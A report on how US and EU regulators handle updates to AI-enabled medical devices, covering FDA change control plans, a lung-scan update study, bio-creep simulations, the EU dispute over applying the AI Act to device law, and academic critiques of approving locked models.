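| Software that analyses skin lesions for primary care staff | Use with two more smartphones whose cameras meet the set specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
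| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder at certain sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity and support for more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |
| System that highlights possible cancers during imaging with a drug | Processing images 20 percent faster with equivalent accuracy | Use in a new patient population or with a different dosing regimen |

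A change that tests well still needs a new application if the plan doesn't cover it. In the feeding-tube example, the maker trains the collapsed-lung function on the same image database, and it is as accurate as the original function. The maker still has to apply because FDA has never reviewed that use. In the intensive-care example, the maker follows the plan and discovers by accident that the new model can predict instability early. It can't advertise this ability without a new application because the plan didn't include a method for testing predictions.

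The ventilator example shows that the method matters as much as the change. FDA had authorised the retraining, but the maker couldn't use the reference standard it had promised and substituted another. A different reference standard can raise a model's measured performance without improving the model, so FDA would want to review the substitution.

### When an update fails

FDA wants the maker to state in its protocol that it will record an unresolvable failure and will not release the update. The maker may repeat the test, however, if it investigates and finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. A computer fault during testing would seem a fair reason to repeat it, but an unlucky sample of patients would not. The distinction matters because each repeat gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck. If that chance is 5 percent per test, the update has about a 14 percent chance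 of passing at least one of three independent tests.

If a maker departs from its authorised plan, FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, the legal terms for a product that doesn't meet the requirements for sale. FDA could then seek to seize the device or obtain an injunction. A maker can always choose not to make a planned change, or to submit an ordinary application for it instead.

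### Automatic and site-specific updates

An engineer can review each update before release, or the software can update itself, which FDA calls continuous learning. FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates but regards them as more complex. It suggests that makers set boundaries on what the software can change and talk to reviewers before applying.

A maker can send the same update to every device or adapt the model to each hospital. For local versions, FDA asks what conditions at a site justify the difference. The labelling should describe the version that the site uses. An adapted model may suit a hospital's patients better, but the maker has less data to prove it. Suppose 50 hospitals each have 20 patients with a disease, and the model detects 90 percent of cases. If all the hospitals use the same model, the maker can test it on 1,000 patients and estimate its sensitivity to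 within about 2 percentage points. If each hospital has its own model, the maker can test each one on only 20 patients, and the margin is about 13 points, so the maker could easily miss a serious loss of accuracy at one hospital.

FDA is willing to consider continuous learning, but it is not yet common. By June 2025 FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, all with locked algorithms, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025), a law firm's account of a conference session. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a paper that supports the approach, argues that one-time validation cannot suit AI models because they evolve as they encounter new data, but none of the devices FDA had authorised by that date evolved in this way. A device with a PCCP was still a locked model, which its maker could replace from time to time with another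 locked model. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that an authorised plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model.

Trade press reports put the number of devices with a PCCP at about 107 by August 2025. This rough figure suggests that at most around a tenth of authorised AI-enabled devices had one. The total does not show how many of the plans cover retraining, new inputs or new groups of patients. In 2024, FDA noted that most of the applications with plans it had reviewed were for machine learning devices. The work involved may be one reason for the modest number. Morgan Lewis describes PCCPs as efficient but says they take more effort at the start than a traditional application.

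Changes to generative AI may be hard for a maker to specify in advance. Morgan Lewis reports that FDA is open to considering changes based on generative AI under a PCCP. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should assess the risks of generative AI devices, evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

### An update to a lung-scan device

Fibresolve, made by the American company IMVARIA, is one device with an approved plan. It analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors find it hard to tell the disease apart from more than 200 others, and sometimes need a surgical biopsy. FDA authorised the first version, along with a PCCP, through the De Novo route in 2024.

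The first version used only the scan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. IMVARIA added a second neural network to process this information and combined its output with the original model's. If any of the extra information is missing, the device uses the original model alone.

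The plan required the new version to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the old one. It also had to pass a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the new version could be worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case 10 percentage points. The researchers ran both versions on data from the 300 patients in the study that had supported the original authorisation, 83 of whom had the disease.

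| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily, since even the lower ends of the intervals were far from a 10-point loss. It found three more people with the disease than version 1 and raised three fewer false alarms. The versions disagreed on ten patients, so version 2 must have been right about eight of them and version 1 about the other two. Only those two patients lost a correct result, which addresses the worry that a retrained model with a similar overall score might make errors in entirely different patients.

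The evidence for an actual improvement is weaker. A split of eight to two could be due to chance, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, acknowledge that the differences were not statistically significant. Among patients whose lung function was still good, both versions detected only 11.8 percent of cases, so the extra information didn't help with early disease. The margin was also generous, since it would have allowed a true loss of sensitivity of nearly 10 points, or about eight of the 83 patients with the disease.

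The researchers say that reusing the same 300 patients is an advantage of the PCCP, because a maker doesn't have to run a new clinical study for each revision. IMVARIA did not train either version on those patients. But if it keeps choosing updates by how well they perform on this group, it will gradually favour models that suit these 300 people, and the results will become a worse guide to how the device performs on anyone else.

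### How small losses add up

A non-inferiority margin is reasonable for a single update, because no study can prove that two models are exactly equal. But if a maker compares each update only with the previous version, small losses can add up. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90 percent and each update may be up to two percentage points worse than the version before it. Sensitivity could fall to 88 percent after the first update, 86 after the second, and 80 after the fifth, even though every update passed its test.

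Comparing each update with the original prevents this, because no version can then fall below 88 percent, however many updates there are. Statisticians call the same problem bio-creep in drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it was compared with.

Comparing an update only with the original version can also miss a decline. If an early update raises sensitivity from 90 to 95 percent, a later one can lower it to 88 and still pass. FDA therefore recommends comparing with both the original and the last version. Sensitivity could still fall from 95 to 93, then 91, then 89, with each update passing both tests. Only a comparison with every earlier version would stop the decline at 93. FDA comes close to this in an appendix, where it asks how the maker will compare an update with "previously validated versions, including the original version".

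Feng and colleagues, biostatisticians at the University of Washington, simulated six policies for approving updates to a device that sorts patients into two groups. The device's maker proposed a new version at each time point. An update had to be better than the comparison version on sensitivity or specificity, and no more than five points worse on the other. They ran each simulation 50 times.

Two of the policies controlled errors over the long run. The first, BAC (for "bad approval count"), required each update to be acceptable in comparison with every version already approved. It also limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time points, by making individual tests stricter when there were many. The limit matters because a maker that proposes enough bad updates will eventually get one through. If each of 20 bad updates has a 5 percent chance of passing by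 luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The second policy, BABR, was similar but relaxed the tests after the maker proved that a version was better than an earlier benchmark.

The table gives results from three of the simulations. In the first, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. In the second, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. In the third, the maker retrained the same kind of model on more and more data.

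| Policy | Comparison required | Gradual decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: final sensitivity | More data: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | None; every update approved | Not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reset | Last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | Original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
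| BAC | Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | Every approved version | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Comparing each update only with the last version caused bio-creep in the first simulation. An average of about nine updates were approved, and together they lowered the device's sensitivity by about seven points and its specificity by nearly as much. Comparing with the original prevented almost all of this loss. But in the second simulation, where the original was a poor model, the device lost much of what it had gained when updates were compared with the original. About 43 versions were approved, and the device ended up about five points worse than under BAC.

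The third simulation supports the argument for allowing updates. Refusing every update was by far the worst policy. Approving everything was the best, because more data nearly always improved the model and the other policies delayed the benefit. All the policies that allowed updates still finished with a sensitivity of around 95 percent, so the strict ones lost hardly any final accuracy. A regulator doesn't know in advance which kind of maker it is dealing with, so it helps that a policy such as BAC did reasonably well in all three simulations.

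These are simulations with invented makers, and the first was designed to produce bio-creep. Feng and colleagues argue that bio-creep could happen without bad intentions, for example if a maker simplifies a model to make it cheaper or repeatedly fits it too closely to its training data. The problem is also more likely with software than with drugs, because a maker can produce new versions so quickly.

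The more serious limitation is that these simulations assumed patients and medical practice stay the same, when changes in patients and equipment are among the main reasons to retrain a model. In another simulation, the researchers let the relative accuracy of different versions change over time, so that a version that was worse on average could look better at a particular moment. BAC approved some of these worse versions, and average sensitivity was more than two points lower than if the maker had never updated the device. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), starts from this weakness and states that the earlier safeguards control errors only if the distribution of the data stays the same.

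Feng and colleagues also found that their policies could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts might examine a device thoroughly every couple of years, while the maker updates it under automatic rules in between. FDA takes a lighter approach. When a maker next applies to change a device, FDA wants a summary of the updates made under the plan to understand how the device now performs, but it does not intend to re-review whether they were adequate. Protection against accumulated loss therefore depends mainly on the comparisons FDA accepted in the original plan and on the maker carrying them out properly.

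## The European dispute over adding AI law to device law

In the EU, device law and AI law together cover the issues that FDA handles alone in the US. The EU's device regulations, the MDR and IVDR, require makers to build secure software but do not mention attacks on trained models. The AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force on 1 August 2024, does mention them. From 2 August 2028, most AI-enabled devices entering the EU market will have to comply with both the AI Act and the relevant device regulation.

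Device makers want to deal only with device law, and the EU could copy into it whatever the AI Act adds. The companies that test devices want the AI Act to keep applying directly. Much of the dispute is about whether a few short clauses in the device regulations already require makers to account for attempts to fool their models.

### What device law requires

Annex I of the MDR lists the safety requirements for devices. Section 17 requires makers to develop software according to the "state of the art", taking account of the development life cycle, risk management "including information security", verification and validation. They must also state the minimum hardware, network and IT security measures that the software needs to run as intended. Section 18 requires them to protect a device, as far as possible, from unauthorised access that could stop it working as intended. Section 14 covers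 harmful interactions between software and the IT systems around it. The IVDR has nearly identical clauses on software.

This gives makers little practical direction, so the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national authorities, published cybersecurity guidance, MDCG 2019-16, in December 2019. It asks makers to plan for security from the first design until they stop supporting the device, and to assess security risks alongside safety risks. Like FDA, it warns that overly strict security can also harm patients. The guidance divides responsibility among the maker, the company that installs the device and the hospital that runs it. It suggests much the same tests as FDA does.

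MDCG 2019-16 is not binding, and it treats a device as software on a network. It gives no advice on corrupted training data or on well-formed images that make a model err. Makers cannot rely on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for connected products, either, because it exempts medical devices.

Still, what counts as "state of the art" changes over time. Researchers have written about adversarial examples for more than a decade, so a notified body could reasonably say that a maker who has never considered them does not meet the current standard. Notified bodies already ask about AI under the MDR. Team-NB, their European association, published a shared questionnaire on AI-enabled devices in November 2024. It treats devices that keep learning in use as certifiable only if the maker can keep them within validated limits.

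### What the AI Act adds on attacks

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI-enabled device is high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body and the model is either the device itself or a safety component of it. Most diagnostic software meets both conditions, but devices in the lowest MDR class generally do not.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the AI Act, narrowed what counts as a safety component (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). A component now qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, which excludes functions that solely improve performance or convenience. A model that shortens scans inside an MRI machine might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules. A stand-alone program that diagnoses disease would still be covered, because it is itself the medical device.

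Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to keep performing consistently throughout their life. The maker must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the maker must also take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to AI:

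- Data poisoning.
- Model poisoning, which corrupts a pre-trained component. For example, a maker might download a general image model and adapt it to brain scans without knowing that someone had tampered with it.
- Adversarial examples, which the article also calls model evasion.
- Confidentiality attacks, which can reveal details of the model or of the patients whose data trained it.

The term "model flaws" also appears in Article 15 without a definition. Unlike the similar list in FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the list in Article 15 is legally binding.

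It is less clear how much the article demands. It uses the word "appropriate" at each important point and sets no level of resistance that a model must reach, so it leaves open the same question as FDA's draft. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also fits some attackers badly, such as a patient who doctors a photograph for a mole-checking app, because the patient is an authorised user. The sentence on adversarial examples has no such limit, so a notified body could still ask about this case, but a maker has some room to argue that the article doesn't cover it.

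Like device standards, the AI Act defines risk by probability and severity. A maker could try to use this definition to argue that attacks on its model are too unlikely to need countermeasures, but it would still have to meet Article 15's separate duty to achieve an appropriate level of cybersecurity, whatever the overall risk estimate.

### Feedback loops and planned changes

Article 15 has a further rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. Even without an attacker, biased outputs from such a system can influence the inputs to its later operations. Makers must eliminate the risk of this feedback loop or reduce it as far as possible.

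Suppose a tool misses 100 of 1,000 bleeds on brain scans. Radiologists catch 80 of them, but they trust the tool on the other 20 and report those scans as healthy. If the maker retrains the model using the radiologists' reports as the correct answers, the next version learns from 20 bleeds labelled as healthy and may miss more bleeds of the same kind. If the maker also takes its test labels from these reports, the test will count these misses as correct answers. One remedy is to have specialists who haven't seen the tool's output label a sample of the scans.

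Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn, changes that the maker determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as one. This exception mentions only systems that continue to learn, but the Act's definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the maker planned in the initial assessment. A maker that replaces one locked model with another every few months can therefore rely on the definition if it planned the replacements in that assessment.

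This is the European counterpart of the American predetermined change control plan, although the AI Act specifies much less about what a plan must contain. The maker has to describe the changes in detail and explain the technical measures that will keep the system in continuous compliance. That includes compliance with Article 15, so a maker planning to retrain every quarter has to explain how each new version will stay resistant to poisoning and evasion. FDA, by contrast, asks for less security documentation when a change to an algorithm leaves the architecture and connections unchanged.

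The exception removes only the need for a new assessment under the AI Act. Under the MDR, a maker must still tell its notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices. For certain higher-risk devices, it must also obtain approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. An update that fully follows an approved AI Act plan could therefore still have to wait for the notified body under device law.

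### One device under both laws

In June 2025 the MDCG and the AI Board, a body of national representatives that coordinates the AI Act, published joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, answering makers' questions about how the AI Act applies alongside device law. The guidance treats the AI Act as complementing device law and encourages makers to build the new duties into their existing processes.

The hypothetical brain-scan tool from the discussion of FDA's method would probably fall into one of the two highest MDR classes, because a missed bleed can kill. It needs a notified body, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act. The table compares the maker's main duties.

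| Subject | Under the MDR | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A process covering the device's whole life | Risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination |
| Quality system | Required | Procedures for managing data and for the AI Act's other duties |
| Technical documentation | Design, risk file, testing and clinical evidence | Details of training, data and planned changes, in the same file |
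| Training data | No separate rules; the maker must validate the software | Checks on where data came from, how well they represent patients, and possible bias |
| Security | Information security and protection from unauthorised access | Measures against attacks on the model, where appropriate |
| Records of use | No general duty to keep automatic logs | Automatic logging of events |
| Human oversight | Safe and usable design, with instructions | Design that lets users understand, question and override the output |
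| Monitoring after sale | A surveillance plan and incident reports | Monitoring of continued compliance; extra incident reports only for breaches of fundamental-rights law |

The requirements in the first three rows largely coincide, and the maker can satisfy both laws with one quality system and one technical file. Most of the new work is in training data and logging. Security needs some new work, but less. Signing the images, as in the earlier example, helps with both laws, but the maker had not tested what happens if an altered image gets through with a valid signature. To comply with Article 15, it would need to either run such a test or explain why one isn't appropriate.

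Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the maker follows the MDR procedure, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment, so the maker does not need a second certificate from another inspector. If the device complies, the maker signs a single declaration of conformity for both laws and applies a single CE mark.

The notified body does gain new powers, however. It can have full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant to its work. If the maker's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. If all other reasonable means have failed, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. That access could help a great deal in testing for evasion, since a tester who can see a model's parameters can usually find an input that fools the model faster than one who sees only its outputs.

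### The missing standard

Makers usually avoid arguing over words such as "appropriate" by following a harmonised standard. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a maker that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The notified body then checks whether the maker followed the standard and does not have to interpret the law itself.

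In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for the AI Act by 30 April 2025. Their work includes prEN 18282, a draft standard on cybersecurity for AI systems. They missed the deadline. By July 2026, Parliament and the Council were saying that the late standards and delays in setting up national assessment arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, an account of the changes by the law firm Taylor Wessing, also connects the later deadlines to the standards.

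Until a harmonised standard exists for Article 15, each notified body has to decide how much protection is enough. One might accept an argument that signed images make evasion impractical, while another might insist on tests of the model. A standard could specify which tests to run, but a common pass mark would be harder to set, because the same drop in accuracy under attack could be harmless in a program that measures bone age and deadly in one that looks for strokes.

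### Section A and Section B

The lobbying concerns Annex I of the AI Act, which lists the EU product laws whose products can contain high-risk AI. Makers of products under the laws in Section A, including medical devices, must comply with the AI Act itself. Section B covers products such as cars, aircraft and trains. An AI system in one of these products can still be high-risk, but almost none of the AI Act's duties apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the law for that product.

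Industry wants medical devices in Section B. The maker of the brain-scan tool would then look only to the MDR for its duties, and would not have to explicitly address data poisoning or logging until the EU added those subjects to device law.

### The testing bodies' case

TIC Council, which represents testing, inspection and certification companies worldwide, wants devices to stay in Section A. So does TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies. Both point out that device law doesn't name attacks such as data poisoning and evasion.

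Naming adversarial examples in Article 15 of the AI Act shifts the burden of argument from the assessor to the maker. Suppose the maker of the brain-scan tool tells its notified body that altered images are a network problem and that signatures solve it. Under the MDR alone, an assessor who wants the model tested has to argue that the state of the art requires it, and the maker can reply that MDCG 2019-16, the official guidance on cybersecurity, doesn't call for such a test. Under Article 15, the assessor can point to the words "adversarial examples" and the maker has to explain what it has done about them, though it may have a good explanation.

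A conventional penetration test begins after the device is built, when any poisoned training data have already affected the model. An assessor with a legal right to inspect the training data has at least some chance of finding out how the maker protected them.

Timing is a further concern, because a move to Section B takes effect on a fixed date while the replacement rules depend on later decisions by the Commission. In its briefing *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), the health campaign group Health Action International warned members of the European Parliament that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose the meaningful obligations that go with it. The group did not think "mirroring" the AI Act's requirements in the MDR and IVDR would close the gap.

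The weakness of this argument is that naming a threat does not ensure that anyone tests for it. A maker could write a page on each attack, declare its measures appropriate and satisfy an assessor who knows little about machine learning. Without a standard, the benefit depends on the assessors' skill.

The testing companies also have a commercial interest, because more requirements mean more paid assessments. TÜV-Verband's *Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU* (2026), in the German lobby register, lists among its aims preserving independent testing by notified bodies and preventing the abolition of recertification. That is a reason to check the association's claim about what device law leaves out, but the claim is correct about the text of the MDR.

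### The industry's case

MedTech Europe, the trade association for device makers, wants a single route through device law. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, it gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The maker must already show clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage safety throughout the product's life. The association argues that a separate procedure for the AI component would repeat this work without adding a meaningful check for patients. It makes the same argument about continuous glucose monitors, where the danger to the patient is inseparable from the device.

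Device law makes the assessor look at the whole product, which helps with attacks as well as errors. The danger of a manipulated glucose reading depends on whether a person looks at it or an insulin pump acts on it, how large a dose the pump can give, and what alarms the patient has. A team that examines only the model could spend months making it more resistant to attack when a limit on the dose would protect the patient better.

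The AI Act already puts its requirements into the MDR assessment, and MDCG 2025-6 tells makers to combine their files, so MedTech Europe overstates its case when it describes a separate procedure. The industry's concerns about unclear boundaries and a shortage of assessors are better supported.

A German position paper in the Bundestag lobby register makes that argument in detail. One compromise under discussion was a *lex specialis* clause, which would give device law priority where it overlapped with the AI Act. According to the paper, the clause would leave many questions about the boundary between the two laws, and the EU's Court of Justice would eventually have to settle those that non-binding guidance couldn't. The clause would also not address the limited capacity of notified bodies, delays in designating them, or AI Act standards that might not fit the standards device makers already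 use.

The notified bodies that certify devices have limited capacity. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Commission, 2025), which would reform device law, lists 51 notified bodies under the MDR and only 19 under the IVDR. The EU has repeatedly extended the deadlines for moving older devices onto the new rules, partly because these bodies could not certify them fast enough. The last extension for medical devices now ends on 31 December 2028. The AI Act's duties start on 2 August that year, so notified bodies may have to learn to assess AI under a new law just as the final wave of older devices reaches them. If a safer version of a product waits an extra year for certification, patients go without it for that year.

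### What the added duties would cost

MedTech Europe and DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for digital technology companies, both say overlapping rules are expensive. Their members would bear the costs, so any figure from either group is a lobby estimate. How much the overlap adds depends on what a company would have spent anyway.

In 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the AI Act, estimated that a small company deploying a high-risk system could face compliance costs of up to €400,000. It based the estimate on a study that the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) helped prepare for the Commission. CEPS researchers replied that much of the total was the cost of setting up a quality management system, €193,000 to €330,000, which a company would pay only if it didn't already have one. The MDR already requires every device maker to have such a system, so device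 makers will have to pay to add procedures for data and AI, but not for a whole new system.

Suppose a maker attributes €500,000 of spending to the AI Act. If €200,000 of that is for a quality system it already runs and €150,000 is for clinical validation that the MDR requires, the Act adds only the remaining €150,000. That might pay for testing the model against attack, documenting the training data and setting up logging.

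The industry's position is somewhat inconsistent. If device law already obliges makers to protect their models from poisoning and evasion, Article 15 should require little new security work, so a lot of new work would mean that makers had not been doing it under device law. Makers can fairly reply that the expense comes from paperwork and delay, not security. That may be true, but it is at least as good an argument for shorter forms and more assessors as for removing the duty.

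The burden would be heavier for small companies. The Commission counts more than 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe. About 90 percent of them are small or medium-sized, and most of those have fewer than 50 employees. Unlike a large company with dozens of products, a firm with 20 employees and one product can't spread the cost of a team that attacks its own models, although its product may be just as easy to fool.

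### The compromise of 2026

The dispute involves two bills from the Commission. The first, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was presented on 19 November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. The second, the device reform COM(2025) 1023, followed on 16 December 2025 and would amend the MDR and IVDR and move them from Section A to Section B. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* called the move a "disruptive shift". The German electrical industry association ZVEI supported it as a way to put the whole conformity assessment into the MDR and avoid contradictions, according to the German trade magazine E-HEALTH-COM (2026).

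The European Parliament tried to reach the same result sooner through the first bill. Its committees on the internal market and on civil liberties proposed abolishing Section A, and on 26 March 2026 the full Parliament voted for a position that put medical devices in Section B. The Council, which represents the member states, had adopted its own position on 13 March (Council of the EU, 2026).

On the night of 6 May, negotiators reached a deal that moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct reach but left medical devices within it. MedTech Europe (2026) said the next morning that this was not the outcome it had sought, and attributed the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*, a commentary for life sciences companies, described the result for devices as a partial compromise.

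The compromise became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. It postpones the AI Act's high-risk duties for devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on a further condition, but the final text sets fixed dates instead, as Taylor Wessing explains. Makers can plan for a known date, but the duties will apply then even if the standards aren't ready. Under the AI Act's transitional rule, devices already on the market by then come under the duties only if their makers significantly change the design. Retraining a model could therefore be expensive if it counts as such a change.

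The new law may also spare makers some duplicated duties. It lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements for particular products through delegated acts, which are detailed rules the Commission makes under powers from Parliament and the Council. The Commission can do this only where, and to the extent that, the product law offers "an equivalent level of protection".

Under this test, the Commission would compare the two laws one duty at a time. For the brain-scan tool, it could quite easily find that the MDR's rules on quality systems are equivalent to the AI Act's and stop applying most of the AI Act's version. Equivalence is harder to establish for Article 15, because the MDR's clause on unauthorised access doesn't obviously protect patients from poisoned training data. The Commission would have to rely on "state of the art" to claim equivalence, or amend device law first. Industry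 would get less repetition and the testing bodies would keep the list of attacks, though neither would get what it asked for. Of the options so far, this one best fits the table above, which shows that only some duties coincide.

### The device reform

The second bill could still overturn this arrangement by moving devices to Section B. It would also change device law in ways relevant to attackers and retraining.

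The Commission proposes to add cybersecurity explicitly to the safety requirements of the MDR and IVDR. Makers would also have to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, even if no patient has been hurt. Under the current rules, a maker reports an incident when it has led, or might lead, to death, serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. The wider duty would warn authorities earlier when, for example, a criminal has stolen the keys to an update server but has not yet harmed anyone. It would be less useful against evasion attacks, because a successful adversarial example can look exactly like an ordinary misdiagnosis, and the maker may never learn that an attack took place.

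The proposal would let a maker and its notified body agree on a predetermined change control plan for retraining. Updates that need no new assessment under the AI Act would then no longer have to wait under the MDR. This would bring European practice close to FDA's, except that dozens of notified bodies, rather than a single agency, would approve the plans. The Commission already complains of diverging practices among these bodies, so one might approve a plan whose allowed loss of accuracy another would reject.

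The proposal would also relax the classification of some medical software. A tool that dropped into the lowest class would no longer need a notified body's review. Because the AI Act treats a device as high-risk only if it needs that review, the tool would also fall outside the Act's high-risk rules, even if devices stayed in Section A.

The reform has wide support in principle. The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), an advisory body of employers, workers and other groups, welcomed the proposal on 29 April by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions. Member states supported its aims but needed more time to agree on the details. EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* (2026) noted in June that the Council still had more work to do before adopting a position.

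On 3 December 2026, the Parliament's public health committee adopted a version that largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband complained the same day that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety, and warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks. The warning suggests that the committee kept at least part of the exemption.

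The Council has since adopted its own position. In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband welcomed some of the progress but again objected to fewer independent checks and lower safety requirements for AI. It suggested lighter and cheaper assessments for makers with a proven record of quality, instead of lower requirements for everyone. The idea has some appeal for conventional devices but would be harder to apply to attacks on models, because a maker with no recorded attacks may have a resistant model, or attackers may not have tried yet.

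Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a common text. Until they do, Regulation 2026/1744 stands, and a maker designing a device for sale in late 2028 must prepare for Article 15 without knowing whether it will still apply. The safest course is to start with work that is sensible under either law, such as recording where the training data came from and testing the model against altered images, and to leave the AI Act's separate paperwork until last.

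## The view that approving products cannot govern systems that keep changing

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) keeps the basic arrangement of device law, in which a maker presents a product and a regulator decides whether the maker may sell it. Some scholars doubt that this arrangement can work for trained models, however carefully the maker writes the plan.

### Why locking a model does not fix its behaviour

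In December 2019, eight months after FDA first proposed approving changes in advance, Babic, Gerke and colleagues responded in *Science*. Their paper, *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, describes what they call the "update problem". Once a regulator has found a model safe and effective, it can either authorise only the version it examined or let the model keep learning. Locking the model to the examined version keeps the evidence valid but gives up much of the benefit of these models, which comes from their ability to keep improving.

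Babic and colleagues also argue that focusing on whether a model is locked or adaptive misses the main risks, which they say are instability and two causes of performance drift, covariate shift and concept drift. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes. Suppose a locked model finds 95 percent of cancers in patients under 60 and 75 percent in older patients. If a fifth of a hospital's cancer patients are older, the model finds 91 percent of cancers there. If that share rises to three fifths, it finds 83 percent. In concept drift, the same input comes to mean something else, for instance because a new drug changes what a blood result implies.

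An unstable model can give different outputs for two nearly identical patients. Instability also matters for security, because someone crafting an adversarial example looks for a small change to the input that flips the output.

Babic and colleagues conclude that regulators should concentrate on continuous monitoring and put less effort into plans for future changes. Three years later, Congress instead gave such plans (PCCPs) a legal basis. *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?* agrees with Babic and colleagues about locking, arguing that a locked model whose training data are out of date could do more harm than an adaptive one.

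The case against relying on locked models seems stronger than the case against predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). A test under a PCCP can stop a bad update before release, while monitoring catches it only after patients have encountered it. Regulators can require both the test and monitoring.

### From the device to the whole system

The same four academics soon made a broader argument in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020). They hold that a device's effect on patients depends on the staff who use it, their training and workload, and even what insurers will pay for, so regulators should examine this whole system rather than the device alone.

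They cite software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms as a warning. The US Medicare agency encouraged its use with payments in the early 2000s, but a later study found that doctors performed no better with it, and in some ways worse, because of how they interacted with it. The software was an older generation, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate today's software is, but it does show that a device can do what its maker promised without helping anyone.

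In another example, from FDA's 2019 discussion paper, a maker retrains an intensive-care alarm. The new version is as accurate as the old one but sounds 15 minutes before the patient becomes unstable. Nurses who reach the bedside and find nothing wrong may begin to discount the alarm, even though the earlier warning looks like an improvement. Only a test with real staff would show whether this happens.

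A device can also change the practice it was trained on. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how treatment prompted by a prediction changes the predicted outcome. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of results would die without extra treatment. A model flags them, doctors treat them, and only 10 die. If the maker retrains the model on these records, the pattern will look fairly safe, and the next version may stop flagging patients who need the extra treatment to survive.

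Gerke and colleagues conclude that a more autonomous device may be easier to regulate, because fewer human reactions come between its output and the patient. Under a full system approach, they write, FDA might authorise a device for one hospital and for named, trained users, after studying that hospital's staffing and workflow, and treat the approval as tentative. They concede that today's regulators lack the expertise, resources and political support to do this. It would also conflict with FDA's long-standing position that it does not regulate the practice of medicine. They therefore propose smaller steps, such as fuller testing with clinicians, compulsory user training and trials in the settings where hospitals will use the device.

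### What a change plan answers

The sceptics' case can be set out as a short argument:

1. An approval certifies a fixed object for a stated use.
2. An adaptive model is not a fixed object, and a general-purpose model has no single stated use.
3. So an approval of either kind of model says little about what patients will actually encounter.

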